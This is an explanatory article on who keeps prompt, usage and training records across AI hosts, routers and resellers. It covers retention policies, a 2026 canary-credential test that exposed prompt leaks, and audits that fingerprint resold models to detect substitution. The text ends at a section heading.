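# Record-keeping, concealment and audit access in AI compute and API services

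## Who holds which records in an AI service chain

An AI service chain is made up of the companies between the developer of an AI model and the people who use it. The developer trains the model, which can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. A host runs the training job, or later the finished model, on machines it owns. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure are among the largest hosts. A router forwards a customer's request to one of several hosts, and a reseller sells access to a model it did not develop and usually does not host. One company can have several of these roles. Google develops its own models, runs them in its own data centres and also hosts competing models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

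Every company in the chain keeps records, mostly to bill customers, find faults and catch abuse. Usage records cover requests to a model, including who sent them, their inputs and outputs, which model answered and what they cost. Training records cover the data, code and settings used to make a model, the intermediate versions saved during training and the amount of computation. A customer that suspects it paid for a better model than it got needs usage records, while a regulator checking whether a developer trained a larger model than it declared needs training records. In both cases, several companies hold parts of the evidence, and some may not want anyone to see it. Under this arrangement, called split custody, no single company has all the records that an outsider would need to reconstruct an event.

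### One request, from the customer to the developer

Suppose an insurer's claims software uses an API (an interface through which one program calls another) to send a letter to a router and request a summary from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The software can log the text it sent, the time, the reply and the model it requested. The insurer decides how long to keep that log and who may read it, and its administrators can edit it.

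The router has to record the insurer's account, the model requested, the host it picked and the amount of text sent each way, because its charges depend on them. Its terms determine whether it also keeps the text, for how long, and which of its staff can read it. The request usually reaches the host under the router's account, so only the router, using its routing record, can match the insurer's letter to a particular call at a particular host.

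If the router picks Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for selling access to models from many developers, Bedrock can log each call in full: the time, the account, the caller's identity, the model, a request number, the text of the prompt and response, and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text). This invocation log is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. The router, as the account holder, has to switch it on, and the insurer cannot. The log entries then go to storage in the router's own AWS account.

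Anthropic sees none of this. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates, and the developer has no access to those accounts, their logs or customers' prompts. If the insurer had called Anthropic's API directly, Anthropic would have held the letter and the summary itself. Under the standard terms in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it would have deleted both within 30 days, unless the law, its usage policy or a separate agreement called for something else.

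### What the large providers keep by default

Providers commonly keep API logs for 30 days. OpenAI logs nearly all use of its API to monitor abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI considers it necessary to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the output of automatic classifiers. Approved customers can get zero data retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI promises not to store prompts or responses after processing a request, with some exceptions. If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image whatever the customer's setting. Some features, such as stored conversations, keep their content until the customer deletes it. OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, on written notice. A customer's ZDR status therefore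 does not establish whether a given prompt still exists, a question that has been disputed in court.

For its strongest models, however, Anthropic requires data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days for every Claude Fable and Claude Mythos model on every platform, with temporary exceptions for eligible customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only show up across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, and raised the question of who keeps the prompts when a model runs on a cloud provider's machines, such as Amazon's.

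The stated arrangements for holding prompts and outputs on Amazon Bedrock changed within five months. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the only permitted setting sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, whereas the data for every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. AWS's instructions at the time stated that customers who chose this setting, `provider_data_share`, were instructing AWS to retain their data and share it with model providers. By November, AWS's *Data retention* stated that AWS itself keeps the text for up to 30 days, does any human review, and shares nothing with the developer. The old setting still works, but it no longer causes any sharing. An investigator who wants to know who could have read a prompt in June therefore needs the June instructions, and would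 be misled by relying on the customer's current settings.

Google and Anthropic differ in how they describe retained data on Google's cloud. Google Cloud tells customers of Claude Fable 5 that they must enable sharing of retained prompts and responses with Anthropic. Anthropic's guidance from July says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's monitoring software examines the logs inside Google's cloud, and Google says that model providers run automated tools on logged data. Even then, it would be unclear whether an Anthropic reviewer could open a prompt there.

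On Microsoft's Foundry platform, which company holds a customer's prompts can depend on the model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and states that prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. For Claude, Microsoft names Anthropic as the company that operates the model and processes the data. InfoQ (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reported that automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's staff to review even when a customer chooses to have Claude hosted on Azure.

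The retention period is less clear at Microsoft than elsewhere. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that the company's privacy page no longer stated the 30-day period and asked whether it still applied. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, replied that it did. In May 2026, the privacy page still gave no period.

The table compares the four providers. Its entries for customer logs also draw on OpenAI's help pages, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and, for retention by model, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

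| Provider | Abuse-monitoring log | Log for the customer | What the model's developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | Nearly all traffic, up to 30 days; ZDR by approval | Audit log of administrative events, such as the creation of a project; off until an owner of the account enables it | OpenAI is the developer and holds the log |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Fable: all traffic, up to 30 days. OpenAI's models, apart from its open-weight ones: flagged traffic, up to 30 days. Claude Opus 4.8: none | Invocation log with full text; off by default | No logs, prompts or responses |
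| Google Cloud | Most Google models: flagged prompts, up to 90 days, with an exemption for customers on a master agreement. Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna: all traffic, up to 30 days | Request-response log; off by default | For Claude Fable 5, the customer must allow sharing with Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI's models: samples of flagged traffic, no period given | Optional store of prompts and responses in the customer's Azure account | OpenAI: no prompts or responses. Anthropic: operates Claude and processes the data |

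The defaults favour the provider's purposes over the customer's. The log that helps a provider catch abuse is on unless someone obtains an exemption, but someone usually has to turn on the log that would help a customer prove what happened. A customer who discovers a problem on day 40 may find that neither log exists.

Some Anthropic customers will be able to keep the monitoring data themselves, in cloud storage they control. This is part of a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic began to phase in during autumn 2026.

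### One training job, from the developer to the rented cluster

A training job involves fewer companies but far more machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assesses what a host can know about such a job, based on interviews with cloud companies and the privacy policies of six of them, large and small. It also assesses how far a customer could falsify each kind of record.

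| Record | Who holds it | Can the developer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Host | Much of it, yes |
| Type and number of chips rented, hours of use | Host | Hardly or not at all |
| Power consumption, traffic between machines | Host | Partly, by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some hosts | Partly, as with power and traffic |
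| Code, training data, settings | Developer | The host normally cannot inspect these |

There is no standard retention period. Hosts keep such records for as long as the law or their own business requires, and the developer keeps its code, data and saved versions of the model for as long as it chooses. Hosts' terms generally bar their staff from accessing a customer's data unless the customer agrees, the cluster needs it to keep working properly or the law requires it. The rules for hosts' own business records are looser, and hosts share some of these records with fraud-prevention partners, marketing vendors and government agencies that have a legal right to request them.

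A regulator with access only to the host would learn that someone ran 20,000 chips for two months, but would have to infer the rest. If it had access only to the developer, it would get a detailed account of the model but would have to trust the developer that nothing was missing.

### How records mislead

Someone can withhold or destroy records without forging anything. For example, a hospital might complain to its host on day 20 about dangerous advice from a triage assistant. The host might promise to look into it but let its ordinary 30-day deletion run, destroying the evidence.

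Records can also be altered. For example, a reseller could send its customers' requests to a cheap model and replace that model's name in the usage report with the name of an expensive one. The report would still look complete because it would show the right number of requests at the right times.

In the remaining case, the records are misleading because they are split between custodians. A developer trains a model halfway at one host, then copies the saved version to another host and finishes there. Each host has an accurate and complete record of a job too small to require a report by law. Only someone who combines the two records can see that they describe one large job.

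It is hard to tell from a gap in the records what caused it. Suppose a host's log for a training cluster has no entries for nine hours. The host may have omitted them on the developer's behalf, to hide part of a job the developer does not want to declare, or for its own benefit, to hide an outage for which it would owe a refund. An intruder may have deleted the entries to cover up a theft of the model, or the logging software may have failed.

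Comparison with other records can help separate these explanations. If the host is protecting itself, the developer's records should contradict the host's, since the developer knows that its job stopped. A fault in the logging software will often have affected other customers in the same hours. A break-in may have left traces in login records on systems that the intruder did not reach. The hardest case is a host acting for the developer, because the two companies can make their accounts agree. An investigator would then need a source that neither company controls, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings.

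Innocent gaps in logs are common, so an auditor should expect them. By its published design, Bedrock's invocation log records calls to one of the service's network addresses, `bedrock-runtime`, but not to another, `bedrock-mantle`. If an engineer moves an application from the first to the second, the log stops recording its calls, although the application runs as before.

### What an auditor has to ask

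Bedrock's log also illustrates the questions an auditor asks about any set of records, such as whether each entry is accurate. AWS fills in every field automatically except an optional set of tags, which the caller supplies, so a tag reading "production" shows only that the caller entered that word.

Checking the entries in a log does not show whether the log is complete. An auditor could pick a hundred entries, confirm every one and never learn that half the traffic went through the other address. To test for completeness, the auditor starts from an event known to have taken place, such as a request in the insurer's own files, and looks for the matching entry in the log.

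The auditor then asks who could have changed the records. The invocation log sits in the account holder's storage, where the account holder's administrators may be able to delete it, so it is better evidence for a complaint against AWS than for the account holder's own defence. Anthropic keeps a stronger record of access to the prompts it retains itself. Each time a human reviewer opens one, an entry goes into a log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify. This helps protect customers against reviewers who read prompts without a valid reason, but Anthropic does not say what the log's administrators could do.

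The final question is whether a record can be checked against an independent source. Reconciliation means checking one set of records against another that should give the same total, and it is a stronger test when the two sets are more independent. AWS produces both the token counts in the invocation log and the bill, so a match between them is not independent confirmation. A count made by the customer's own software before the text was sent would provide a real test. Settings present the same difficulty. A customer whom Microsoft has exempted from abuse monitoring can look up the `ContentLogging` attribute, which is "false" when storage is off and absent otherwise. The customer can confirm the setting this way, but not what Microsoft has stored.

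### Compute providers as record keepers

Hosts are attractive to regulators because they already hold records that are hard for developers to falsify. Heim and colleagues made the fullest early case for this idea. They argue that rules for the largest AI models depend on what developers choose to report, and that developers have growing reasons to slant those reports. A host is separate from the developer, serves several developers, and must measure usage anyway to send invoices. The paper compares hosts to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records of transactions, and investigate suspicious ones.

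Under the proposal, hosts would secure the models in their care, keep records, verify what customers declare and, where the law provides for it, cut off those who break the rules. Record keeping requires little that is new. The host retains information on who used how much, mostly keeps it confidential, and produces it when an authority has a legal right to it or an accident needs tracing. Verification requires the host to take a more active role. If a developer declared that it was training several small models, which would escape a reporting rule, the host would check whether the pattern of use fits. A single very large training job can be recognised by tens of thousands of chips running at a steady rate, heavy and regular traffic between them, and little contact with the internet. The host can also use billing data to calculate an upper limit on the customer's total computation.

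Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished between AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They doubt that the classifiers would be as accurate on commercial clouds, where software and hardware vary more than in the research data. They also note that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A developer can disguise a job or split it among hosts, so hosts would have to report in a common format and share information. A host also cannot verify which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a safety test unless it can see the code and data, or the chips can certify such facts without revealing the code or data.

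The paper based its American case on Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which aimed to make hosts identify foreign customers and report their largest training jobs. As Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*, the order has since been revoked. Ansari applies the same idea to serving requests, where identity checks must handle large numbers of small, automated calls and monitoring intrudes much further on users' privacy. Of the 20 mechanisms Ansari examines for monitoring, verification and enforcement, 15 already have some commercial technology behind them. That readiness depends on the cooperation of the company serving the model, and none of the 20 would be adequate against a state that served a model and wanted to deceive.

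The bank analogy is also weak when hosts and developers cooperate, and they often have a shared financial interest in doing so. Heim and colleagues cite the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, as well as Google, which is both host and developer. They write that in such cases both sides gain from fast progress and have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". A host's shares in a developer lose value if a regulator halts the developer's training job. A host that sells much of its capacity to one developer risks that income by reporting the developer. A developer that cannot quickly find as many chips elsewhere also depends on its host, and will hesitate to dispute the host's bills or logs in public.

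The paper's remedies include spot checks on hosts, a register of advanced chips that would make an undeclared cluster harder to hide, protection for whistleblowers, licences that depend on honest reporting and, in the longer term, rules or antitrust action to keep hosts and customers sufficiently independent. Most of these need a regulator with its own staff and legal powers, an expense that using hosts as intermediaries was partly meant to avoid. Until such checks exist, a regulator can still make some use of records from a host with a conflict of interest by considering whether that host would gain from overstating or understating computation. A host that has invested in a developer has a strong reason to understate that developer's computation and little reason to exaggerate it, so its report of a very large training job is probably true, but the regulator can infer very little if it reports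 nothing.

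## Bait credentials in two million prompts: the Dragos test of 2026

Customers usually have to trust a provider's claim that it deletes their prompts, because the provider holds the records needed to check it. HD Moore, chief research officer at the US cybersecurity firm Dragos, found a way to test such claims without those records. Between July and November 2026, his team sent AI services nearly two million requests containing bait credentials, then watched for anyone using them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, which quotes Dragos's November 19 blog post at length, describes intruders stealing prompts from companies that host models, resellers reading prompts with ordinary logging tools, and providers that appeared to ignore customers' privacy settings.

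### How the bait worked

Each piece of bait, called a canary, was unique and had no legitimate use. Some canaries were web addresses on servers that Dragos controlled. Others were login details, internet domain names, links to private code repositories, or working keys to empty AWS accounts. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore put each secret into only one request to one provider. When somebody opened a link or tried a key, the team could therefore tell which request had contained it and when that request was sent. The hosts and resellers under test could not reach this evidence, which was in the logs of Dragos's own servers and bait accounts.

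The use of a bait credential does not show which company leaked it, since several companies may have handled the request. To narrow this down, Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers, with different bait in each. If three resellers offer a model and somebody uses only the bait sent through the second, the leak must be at that reseller or at a company that handles its requests but not those of the other two.

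This comparison works better when the tester knows the routes, which providers often do not disclose. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the team mapped about 2,000 routes using nested error messages and image downloads. When a request fails, each company may wrap the error it received in its own message, so the final text can reveal the chain of companies. A request that includes the address of an image can also expose the machine that downloads it. Hundreds of the routes included a system the researchers could not identify. A customer on one of those routes would not know which company to ask for records.

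### Break-ins at hosts

Dragos found signs of intrusion at three or more hosts. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* dates the earliest to mid-July and reports that people were still using planted keys and links in November. In the worst case, according to Under30CEO, intruders stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tested some within hours and eventually made tens of thousands of AWS calls with the stolen keys. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to enable AI models in Bedrock at the account holder's expense, and tried to add users so they could get back in later.

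One host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, UA.News reports, yet intruders still used the bait credentials in them. Moore concluded that somebody was copying requests as they entered the host's infrastructure. A search of the model servers alone could have missed the copying.

About 200 keys out of nearly two million requests is roughly 0.01%, but this is a poor measure of the risk to the affected host's customers, because most of the requests went elsewhere. Dragos considers it almost certain that the intruders also copied real customers' requests, which the host was processing alongside the bait. None of the three hosts knew of the intrusion until Dragos told them, according to Under30CEO. Their own monitoring had either not recorded the theft or not alerted anyone to it.

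### Resellers with ordinary logs

Other leaks required no break-in. Dragos tested a marketplace where resellers compete to serve customers' requests, and found that several resellers could read and keep prompts using the marketplace's standard logging functions. Bedrock's invocation log lets an account holder do much the same. A customer who buys from a reseller therefore has to trust the reseller not to read or keep prompts, whatever the model's host has promised.

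Moore also concluded that some resellers passed prompts on to people who later used the test credentials. The comparison of routes is good evidence that the bait leaked through those resellers, but weaker evidence that they passed it on deliberately, because a thief with access to a reseller's logs would leave the same pattern.

### Requests that reached MiniMax

The best-documented failure of a privacy setting involved MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer listed in Hong Kong. Dragos's blog post did not name the company, but Moore later identified it to Reuters, whose report The Standard published as *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. Links that Dragos sent through several providers were repeatedly opened from an internet connection in Singapore two to three days later.

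From July through October, this happened to more than half of the requests for MiniMax's models, according to UA.News. Among requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds. Both figures cover only MiniMax requests, not all two million prompts.

MiniMax publishes models that other companies can run on their own machines, which gave Moore a control group. The links were opened only when a provider forwarded the request to MiniMax's cloud, not when independent hosts ran the models. This rules out the models as the cause. It also makes the routers an unlikely cause, to the extent that the same routers served both groups.

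One link appeared in a channel on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace chat service, 24 days after Dragos had submitted it through a US provider. Sentinel Assam's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access* reports that three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos also detected unusual activity from the Moscow region involving links sent to MiniMax, but could not establish that anyone had opened them from Russia.

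The openings from Singapore appeared to stop on October 22. After that, the researchers saw attempts to download private code repositories mentioned in requests to MiniMax. They could not tell who was behind the attempts or whether any code was taken.

The no-retention setting failed here partly because it only filters hosts by their stated policies. OpenRouter, a router that Dragos used in the test, lets a customer apply the setting to a whole account or a single request. According to OpenRouter's documentation from before the incident, the setting restricts requests to endpoints with a zero-retention policy, where an endpoint is one model at one host. As Moore noted, the setting does not bind any other company to which that host forwards the prompt.

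Customers may not have known which host came first. 一色 explains in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと* that OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 80 hosts and by default picks the host based on factors such as price and availability. Two identical requests can go to different companies unless the customer specifies one. By early September 2026, OpenRouter was handling about 115 trillion tokens a week.

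### What the companies said

MiniMax attributed the openings to a security system. It said the system collected and stored web links from messages that reached its models through other providers, and automatically opened some to check for threats. MiniMax said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links, and that the activity had ended. In the requests it examined, it found no evidence that customers' conversations or the models' replies had reached third parties.

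This could explain the visits from Singapore, since a system that stores links and checks them in batches would open them after a delay. MiniMax would still have kept parts of prompts that customers had asked not to have stored. A link can be the most sensitive part of a prompt if anyone with the link can open the document. A company earlier in the chain may not have passed the customers' instructions on to MiniMax.

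MiniMax's statement did not address the Feishu chat or the attempted code downloads. The chat may have a harmless explanation, such as a security system posting suspicious links for staff to review, but MiniMax did not offer one. MiniMax has deleted the links the system collected, which was the right response to a privacy complaint, but outsiders now cannot easily check how many there were.

Atlas Cloud, a US company that sells access to MiniMax's models, told Reuters it had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that customers' data would not be processed in China. MiniMax still operated the machines there. Atlas Cloud said MiniMax's explanation matched its own finding that the links were opened after it had forwarded the prompts, not on its own systems. It stopped forwarding requests and warned users of three MiniMax models to treat any secrets they had submitted as exposed. It is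 unclear from Atlas Cloud's comments whether it told MiniMax which customers had asked for no retention.

Novita, another host, blamed a mistake in its routing settings. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that the mistake sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax's own API from May 28 to November 11. The reported explanation omits how many requests were involved and why nobody noticed for five and a half months. If MiniMax charged for those calls, its invoices would have included charges for requests that Novita should have handled on its own machines. Checking the invoices against Novita's routing records could have exposed the error without bait credentials.

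Together AI's leak began when an AI coding agent exposed a credential for a GitHub code repository. An outsider used the credential to download stored samples of prompts sent to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 in June and July. The reported account does not explain why Together AI kept the samples, how many there were or whether any came from customers who had asked for zero retention. Since Dragos began its test in July, the June samples could not have contained its canaries.

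Phala reported that on October 21 and 22 an attacker broke into a server handling OpenRouter's requests for a DeepSeek model, and may have had access until November 8. The attacker obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines. The uncertain end date suggests that Phala could not tell from its records when the attacker left. The break-in began in the same two weeks as the theft of about 200 keys, but that alone does not show that Phala was the host in that case.

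Dragos found signs of intrusion at three or more hosts, but only two of these disclosures, from Together AI and Phala, describe intrusions. Novita and Atlas Cloud describe requests that went to MiniMax. StreamLake may also have been a route to MiniMax, since Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* lists it alongside Atlas Cloud, Novita and OpenRouter.

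### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter said it had found no evidence of a breach in its own systems. It removed three providers, tightened its privacy requirements and notified every customer who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints until they pass a validation check. According to Network Security Magazine, some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so Dragos did not necessarily catch all 125 endpoints leaking. Atlas Cloud voluntarily took its models off the platform while it completed security tests.

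Reports conflict on which providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* both name Together AI, Phala and Novita. Both draw on the same article in BleepingComputer, a security news site, so their agreement is weak evidence, though ENTER.CO also lists OpenRouter's official statement as a source. Network Security Magazine reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three, and that nothing linked the companies' disclosures to the removals. The identification is plausible but unconfirmed, and a reporter could have inferred it from seeing three removals and three disclosures in the same week.

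OpenRouter will also use canaries permanently to check whether hosts forward or leak requests. Previously, it relied on a host's stated policy when it applied a customer's no-retention setting. Canaries will give it some evidence of what the host does. How much evidence they give depends on how many it sends and what a leak would look like.

### How many canaries a test needs

Suppose a host misuses a share *p* of the prompts it handles, picking them at random, and that every misuse triggers the bait. A single canary then stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* canaries all stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one of them reveals the misuse is

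1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the host misuses one prompt in a thousand, the chance that it misuses at least one of 3,000 canaries is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. The table lists the number of canaries needed for other rates of misuse.

| Share of prompts misused | Canaries for a 95% chance of detection | Canaries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
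| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When only a small share of test requests leads to an opened link, a tester can divide three by that share to get the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one visit. Widespread misuse therefore takes few requests to detect. More than half of the test requests for MiniMax's models led to an opened link, so a customer who sent five links by the same mix of routes and waited a few days would probably have seen at least one visit. Free services can generate such links in minutes.

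Rare misuse takes far more requests to detect, and even a large total can leave few for each route when a tester divides it among many. Two million requests spread evenly over 2,000 routes would be 1,000 per route. That would give a 95% chance of catching a host that misuses 0.3% of prompts, but only a 63% chance if it misuses 0.1%. Dragos may not have spread its requests evenly, in which case its chances were better on some routes and worse on others.

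The calculation also assumes that misuse triggers the bait. An intruder looking for passwords will probably try an AWS key, but a company that copies prompts to train a model may never open a link in them, in which case no number of canaries would reveal the copying. If only one misuse in ten triggers the bait, the tester has to replace *p* with *p*/10. With 3,000 canaries, the chance of detecting misuse of one prompt in a thousand then falls from 95% to 26%.

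Companies and intruders also do not necessarily pick prompts at random. A dishonest host might read only one law firm's prompts, and a researcher's canaries would not detect this. If an intruder copies live traffic for two days in October and the host stores nothing, canaries sent in September will not detect the theft. A tester has to keep sending canaries throughout the period being tested, and they have to look like ordinary requests, or a host could learn to avoid them.

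### What silence and a hit can show

A host may have kept a prompt even if nobody uses the bait in it. At Novita, the openings from Singapore appeared to stop on October 22, but by its own account the company continued to send some requests to MiniMax until November 11. During those 20 days, a customer watching only for visits to a link could have concluded that the forwarding had ended. A canary among Together AI's stored samples would have given no signal until an outsider took the samples and used the canary.

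A tester can also stop watching too soon. The visits from Singapore came after two or three days and the Feishu link surfaced after 24 days, but Dragos saw some addresses opened months after a single request. Filters that remove passwords and keys from prompts protect the customer, but they can also give false reassurance. If a filter deletes the bait before it reaches the host, the tester learns nothing about how the host treats prompts.

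OpenRouter will face this difficulty when it decides whether to restore an endpoint's zero-retention status. Canaries can give it grounds to refuse, but to confirm that a host deletes prompts it would need other evidence, such as an inspection of the host's storage or protected hardware that the host cannot read. The definition of retention also needs care, because OpenRouter's documentation did not count prompts held temporarily in a host's working memory as retained.

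A used canary is much stronger evidence. Because each secret was in a single request, its use shows that a person or program obtained it from that request, barring a leak at Dragos itself, but does not show why. An automatic security scan, a curious employee or a thief could open the link. A model with a web-browsing tool may also open it while preparing an answer, as the customer intended, and OpenRouter's no-retention setting does not cover such tools. A delay of two days makes that last explanation unlikely.

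Activity after the bait is touched can narrow the possible explanations. Somebody who uses a stolen key to search for passwords and create new users is almost certainly an attacker. A single visit to a web address is more ambiguous, as is a burst of visits from a workplace chat, because some chat software opens links automatically to make previews. An investigator trying to find out why the link was in Feishu would need the message it arrived in, the name of the account that posted it and MiniMax's record of how it obtained the link. Canaries would not help a customer who also worries that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, because they reveal who used a prompt's contents, not which model answered it.

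## Resold model access: testing which model answered and what was billed

Someone who buys access to GPT-5 from a reseller gets text and a bill, and neither proves that GPT-5 wrote the text. The reseller decides where each request goes and keeps the record. A customer who cannot see that record has to infer from the answers which model wrote them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of resellers this way, choosing ones whose services academics had used in published research.

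The researchers, most of them at the German security institute CISPA, call these services shadow APIs. A shadow API resells access to proprietary models through its own account with the developer or another supplier, gets around the developer's regional restrictions, and does not document where it sends requests. OpenRouter does not meet the definition because it discloses where it sends requests.

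### How the audit found 17 services

Zhang and colleagues started with the 2,113 papers accepted at ICLR and ACL in 2024 that had published code. The code for 92 of these papers called a language model through an API, and in 21 of those cases it specified an official model but sent the request to a reseller's address. The researchers searched GitHub for those addresses, collected any new resellers' addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. By December 2025 they had identified 17 reseller services and 187 papers that used them. Of those papers, 116 had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

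A customer with a complaint would have had trouble finding anyone to answer it. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since closed.

Zhang and colleagues chose three services for detailed tests, which they call A, E and H. All three were popular and publicly accessible, and sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. From September to December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. They do not extend the results to the other 14 services.

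### Different answers under the same name

The first tests put the same exam questions to the official APIs and to the resellers. Some endpoints did well; service E, for example, scored on average only 2.64 percentage points below the official APIs on mathematics and science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through service A than through the official API on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The largest drop was on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, where Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

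A separate identity test matched the model at all three resellers to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that they had not swapped it for something worse. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers may have switched off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money, but cutting prompts short could also have lowered the scores. The three results were within a percentage point of each other, so a shared supplier or setting seems more likely than three separate faults.

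Zhang and colleagues therefore separate test results from conclusions about the reseller. The MedQA scores show that customers did not get the behaviour the official API would have given them. The researchers claim evidence of substitution only when replies match a particular other model, and they treat even that match as support, not proof. They use the term "deceptive model claim" when a reseller sells an endpoint under one model's name but its replies match another's. The term leaves open whether the reseller intended the mismatch. A reseller could have bought mislabelled access from another reseller and passed it on in good faith. To prove intent, an investigator would need internal evidence such as routing settings, supplier invoices or messages between staff.

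### Fingerprinting a model

The identity test came from *LLMmap* (2024), by Dario Pasquini and two colleagues, which describes how to recognise a model by its answers. The tester sends questions chosen because models answer them differently. A classifier trained on the replies of known models finds the one whose replies are closest and reports how close they are. The tester needs no access to the model's internals, so the method works for closed models such as GPT-5, as long as the tester has collected replies from the real one.

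At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a model other than the one being sold. Three more endpoints matched the model being sold, but at a distance more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

Some of the 11 failures are more suspicious than others. Six matched a smaller model or one that does less reasoning, which would save a reseller money. For example, GPT-4o mini at service H matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small model anyone can download, although H charged 9% more than OpenAI. One matched a different version of DeepSeek's chat model. The other four matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller has little to gain from that, so these may be classifier errors, or the reseller may have sent requests to whichever model it had available.

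Even when a classifier's match suggests substitution, it can identify the wrong model. The classifier matched the model sold as GPT-5 at services A and E to GLM-4-9B, another small downloadable model, yet the model sold there scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the claimed model on standard tests. But a model as small as GLM-4-9B should do much worse at competition mathematics, so it is more likely that the classifier was wrong or that the resellers sent the mathematics questions to a different model.

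The significance of the 11 failures depends on how often the classifier flags an honest seller. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three honest and three not. It raised false alarms in 3% of trials and missed 5% of substitutions. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, reports five false alarms in 16 trials with the same tool. If all 24 endpoints were honest, seven or eight would fail at that rate, and fewer than one at the rate Zhang and colleagues found.

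The audit's second test, which compares whole samples of replies, provides better support. On the AIME questions, it also rejected 11 endpoints, ten of which had failed the fingerprint test. Random errors would be very unlikely to produce that much agreement. But both tests could have detected something other than a swap, such as a hidden instruction that the reseller added to every prompt.

### Asking about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

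Fang and colleagues look for questions that a model answers the same way every time but other models often answer differently. These questions ask about moderately obscure facts, because most models answer correctly about well-known facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones change each time. The stable answers are often wrong, but a repeated mistake identifies a model as well as a correct answer does.

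The tester asks the official API to propose such facts, each with a number as its answer, then asks about each one again under different settings and keeps those where the number stays the same. In another round, the tester measures the official model's error rate, which is how often it still disagrees with its recorded answers. The tester then puts the questions to the reseller and counts the mismatches. The reseller fails if a model with the official error rate would produce that many mismatches less than 5% of the time. The calculation uses a cautious upper estimate of that rate to make a false accusation less likely.

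In trials across 16 endpoints, the method caught all 155 substitutions that might benefit a seller, with no false alarms in 16 trials of the genuine model. In a later test of 28 endpoints at six reseller platforms, seven failed, six of them selling Claude models. In the clearest case, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers normally differed between runs on 1.3% of the questions, while answers from the version on one platform differed on 43.8%. Two of the seven failures were close to the threshold.

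The two audits differ on whether a low price is a useful warning. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a reseller's price and the loss of accuracy, but their sample of 24 endpoints across eight models is too small to rule one out. Fang and colleagues compared prices within seven platforms that each sold a cheaper and a more expensive version of Claude Opus 4.6. The cheaper version failed on five of the platforms, and the more expensive version failed on one. A discount is therefore a reason to test, but paying more does not guarantee the real model.

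### Comparing two samples of replies

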